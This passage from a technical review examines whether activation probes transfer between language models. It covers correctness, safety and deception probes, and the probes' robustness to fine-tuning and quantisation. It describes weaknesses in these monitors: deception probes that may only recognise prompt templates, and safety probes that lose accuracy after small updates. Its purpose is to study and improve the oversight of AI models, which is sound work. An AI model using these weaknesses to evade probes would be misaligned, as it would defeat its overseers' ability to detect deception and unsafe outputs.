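GPT-OSS is the only mixture-of-experts model in the mathematics tests, and Bakker and Louizos suggest that this may hinder transfer. It can't prevent transfer in general, since the trivia probes work well on the same model. Transfer may also suffer because GPT-OSS reasons before presenting a solution, so its first 128 tokens may not correspond to those of a model that begins the solution immediately. Trivia probes avoid this problem because they read the prompt, which has the same content for every model.

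Probes can also transfer between models of very different sizes. Bakker and Louizos trained probes on Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, using two-option MMLU questions.

| Probe trained on | Tested on 1B | Tested on 8B | Tested on 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.682 | 0.865 | 0.948 |
| 8B | 0.512 | 0.873 | 0.953 |
| 70B | 0.505 | 0.760 | 0.960 |

The 1B model's probe scores 0.682 on the 1B model and 0.948 on the 70B model, close to the 0.960 of the 70B model's own probe. Bakker and Louizos suggest that the small model's features remain useful in larger models, whereas probes from larger models use distinctions that the small model lacks. A simpler explanation is that all three probes partly detect the model's choice, which predicts the answer well in the 70B model but is probably close to useless in the 1B model.

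The paper concludes that developers could build a probe on the 1B model and deploy it on the 70B one. In this experiment, the labels are the exam's answer key, which is the same for both models. Transfer therefore saves no labelling, only the compute needed to run the 70B model on the training questions. Predicting the 70B model's own errors would be a harder test, because a 1B model gets different questions wrong.

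### Changing the model and the dataset together

A team that needs to monitor a new model often has new kinds of question too. Bakker and Louizos tested this by training probes on MATH and applying them to GSM8K, again after 128 tokens.

| Probe trained on MATH, tested on GSM8K | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary probe, same model | 0.630 |
| Anchored probe, same model | 0.753 |
| Anchored probe from another model | 0.705 |

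The anchored probe trained on another model scores higher than an ordinary probe tested on the model it was trained on. Changing the model lowers the score by 0.048, less than half the amount anchoring adds. No score is reported for a probe trained on GSM8K, so we can't tell how much of the available signal any of these probes detects.

Anchoring also helps on MATH itself, even when the anchored probe uses a single layer (0.816, against 0.779 for an ordinary probe at the same depth), so the extra layers aren't the main reason. Two other features may explain the gain. The anchored probe has 300 inputs instead of several thousand, so it is less able to overfit its training data. The angles are also nonlinear functions of the activation, so a logistic regression on them can separate classes that a linear probe can't.

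Anchored probes also generalise better between trivia datasets within one model. An ordinary probe trained on two-option TruthfulQA scores 0.749 on SciQ, and an anchored one scores 0.880. Changing the model as well lowers the anchored score to 0.826. Safety probes gain much less. A BeaverTails probe moved to another model scores 0.651 on Toxic-chat, compared with 0.796 for a Toxic-chat probe moved to another model and tested on BeaverTails. Toxic-chat conversations lie further from the BeaverTails anchors than BeaverTails conversations do from the Toxic-chat anchors, so poor coverage may partly explain the lower score. But mixing anchors from both datasets did not reliably help.

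### A deception probe in three model families

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) used relative representations to move a deception probe between model families. A probe trained on one family detected lies in two others with a mean AUROC of 0.933. The mean fell to 0.821 when the method of eliciting lies also changed.

The main doubt is whether the probes detect lying or only the prompt template. In Nyoma's experiments on transfer between subjects, every lie follows a long instruction to play a fiction game, and the honest answers all follow short, direct questions. Probes trained on 12 facts about one subject (geography, science or history) scored a perfect 1.0 on the other two. Nyoma acknowledges that they may have learned to recognise the template. The cross-family probes could be doing the same if they use the same prompts, since any language model's activations will distinguish a long game instruction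 from a short question.

Nyoma does control for length in a different experiment, by padding the honest prompts with filler until they are as long as the lying ones. The two groups were perfectly separated in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the only model tested. But that experiment uses a different score, which measures how poorly a few directions summarise the activations. The prompts also still differ in content, because one describes a game and the other contains filler.

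The 0.821 is stronger evidence than the 0.933, because a probe that recognises only one template should fail on another. It still wouldn't show that the probe detects deception if both kinds of lying prompt are longer or more elaborate than the honest ones. A better control would use the same fiction game for both classes and tell the model to answer truthfully in half the cases.

### Similar activations don't guarantee a useful transfer

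Checking how closely translated activations match the real ones requires only unlabelled text, but it can be a misleading way to predict whether a probe will transfer. Zhang and Xin (2026) give an example in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*. They fitted a linear map from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M, and the translated activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the larger model's own.

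They then replaced the larger model's activations at one layer with the translated ones while it answered multi-step questions. The share of replies containing the right answer fell from 8.8% to 0.3%, and rescaling the translated vectors to their normal length raised it only to 0.8%. Reinserting the model's own activations in the same way left the share at 8.8%, so the procedure itself did not cause the drop.

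A cosine of 0.97 between the mapped and true activations still leaves room for error, because the part of the mapped vector at right angles to the true activation is about a quarter of the mapped vector's length. Activations in one model also tend to share a large component, so a map can reach a high cosine by reproducing that component while losing what distinguishes one question from another.

This tested whether the larger model can use the translated activations, which is more demanding than reading them with a probe. Later layers need many features to be right at once, whereas a linear probe needs only one direction. The model could also barely do the task to begin with (its baseline was 8.8%). The result therefore doesn't contradict the success of translated probes.

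A probe can still transfer when the map between models fits poorly overall. The maps in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* explain only 13% to 47% of the variance in activations for the texts used to test the probes, yet the probes keep most of their signal. This can happen as long as the map preserves the direction the probe uses.

Bakker and Louizos looked for a similar warning sign in the anchors. They hid the anchors' identities and tried to match 600 of them between two models using only the distances among them. They recovered 21% of the matches, compared with 0.16% by chance, which is good evidence that models arrange examples in similar ways. For models from different families, they recovered only 5% to 10%, depending on the dataset. But the agreement between two models' anchor distances had a rank correlation of 0.15 with the transferred probe's AUROC, so it can't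 identify which transfers will fail.

### After fine-tuning or quantisation

Developers also update models that already have probes, by fine-tuning them on new data or quantising them (storing the weights with fewer bits to save memory). A probe copied from the old model to the updated one is much more likely to work than one copied between unrelated models, because the updated model starts with the old one's coordinates.

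Duan (2026) built a benchmark for this problem, *Do activation monitors survive model updates?*, and Bakker and Louizos adopted its set-up. They trained probes on Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B to tell unsafe requests from harmless ones that sound similar, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. They then fine-tuned the models on 256 or 512 examples, half of which taught them to refuse harmful requests, and retested the original probes. The table gives the range of average changes in AUROC, in points of 0.01. "Six layers" means that the angles use the joined activations of six layers.

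| Change to the model | Ordinary probe | Anchored, one layer | Anchored, six layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, quantised | −3.6 to −2.3 | −2.6 to −2.3 | −0.3 |
| 7B, quantised | −0.3 to −0.2 | −0.4 to −0.2 | −0.1 to +0.1 |
| 3B, fine-tuned | −9.8 to −8.0 | −7.4 to −4.0 | −4.2 to −3.3 |
| 7B, fine-tuned | −8.1 to −4.8 | −13.0 to −6.5 | −1.2 to −0.1 |

Duan found that fine-tuning damages probes much more than quantisation does, as did Bakker and Louizos. Training on a few hundred examples lowered probe performance by eight points, a surprisingly large loss, so a probe needs retesting even after a minor update.

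The six-layer anchored probe holds up best, but this may be because it reads six layers at once, so damage to one layer matters less, rather than because of the anchors. The ordinary probes each read one layer, and the single-layer anchored probes do worse here than on the fine-tuned 7B model. An ordinary probe on the same six layers would test this explanation, but the comparison doesn't include one. Running the anchors through the updated model again, instead of keeping their old activations, didn't reliably help.

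### A transferred probe or a new one

The same-model probes in these experiments needed few labels. Bakker and Louizos trained them on about 470 to 600 examples for trivia, 600 for safety and 2,000 for MATH. On BeaverTails, a same-model probe trained on 600 labels scores 0.965, while the transferred probe scores 0.864. Trivia-trained correctness probes work reasonably well with 160 questions. Training a new probe is therefore probably better than transferring one when a few hundred of the target model's outputs can be labelled.

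Labels are often easy to produce in these settings. A program can compare answers to trivia or mathematics problems with a reference, and Llama Guard labelled the safety data automatically. Transfer is more attractive when the data is private, experts must label it, or failures are rare. If a model gives an unsafe reply to one prompt in a hundred, collecting 100 unsafe replies takes about 10,000 prompts.

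Even then, using a transferred probe without any labels is risky, because the failure on GPT-OSS mathematics came without warning. Checking a probe usually takes fewer labels than training one. With 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the AUROC of a probe near chance is uncertain by about ±0.11, so 100 labels are enough to tell 0.52 from 0.78. Those labels could also be used to train a new probe, but Bakker and Louizos don't report how a probe trained on so few compares with a transferred one, or whether adding a few target labels to the source data beats both.
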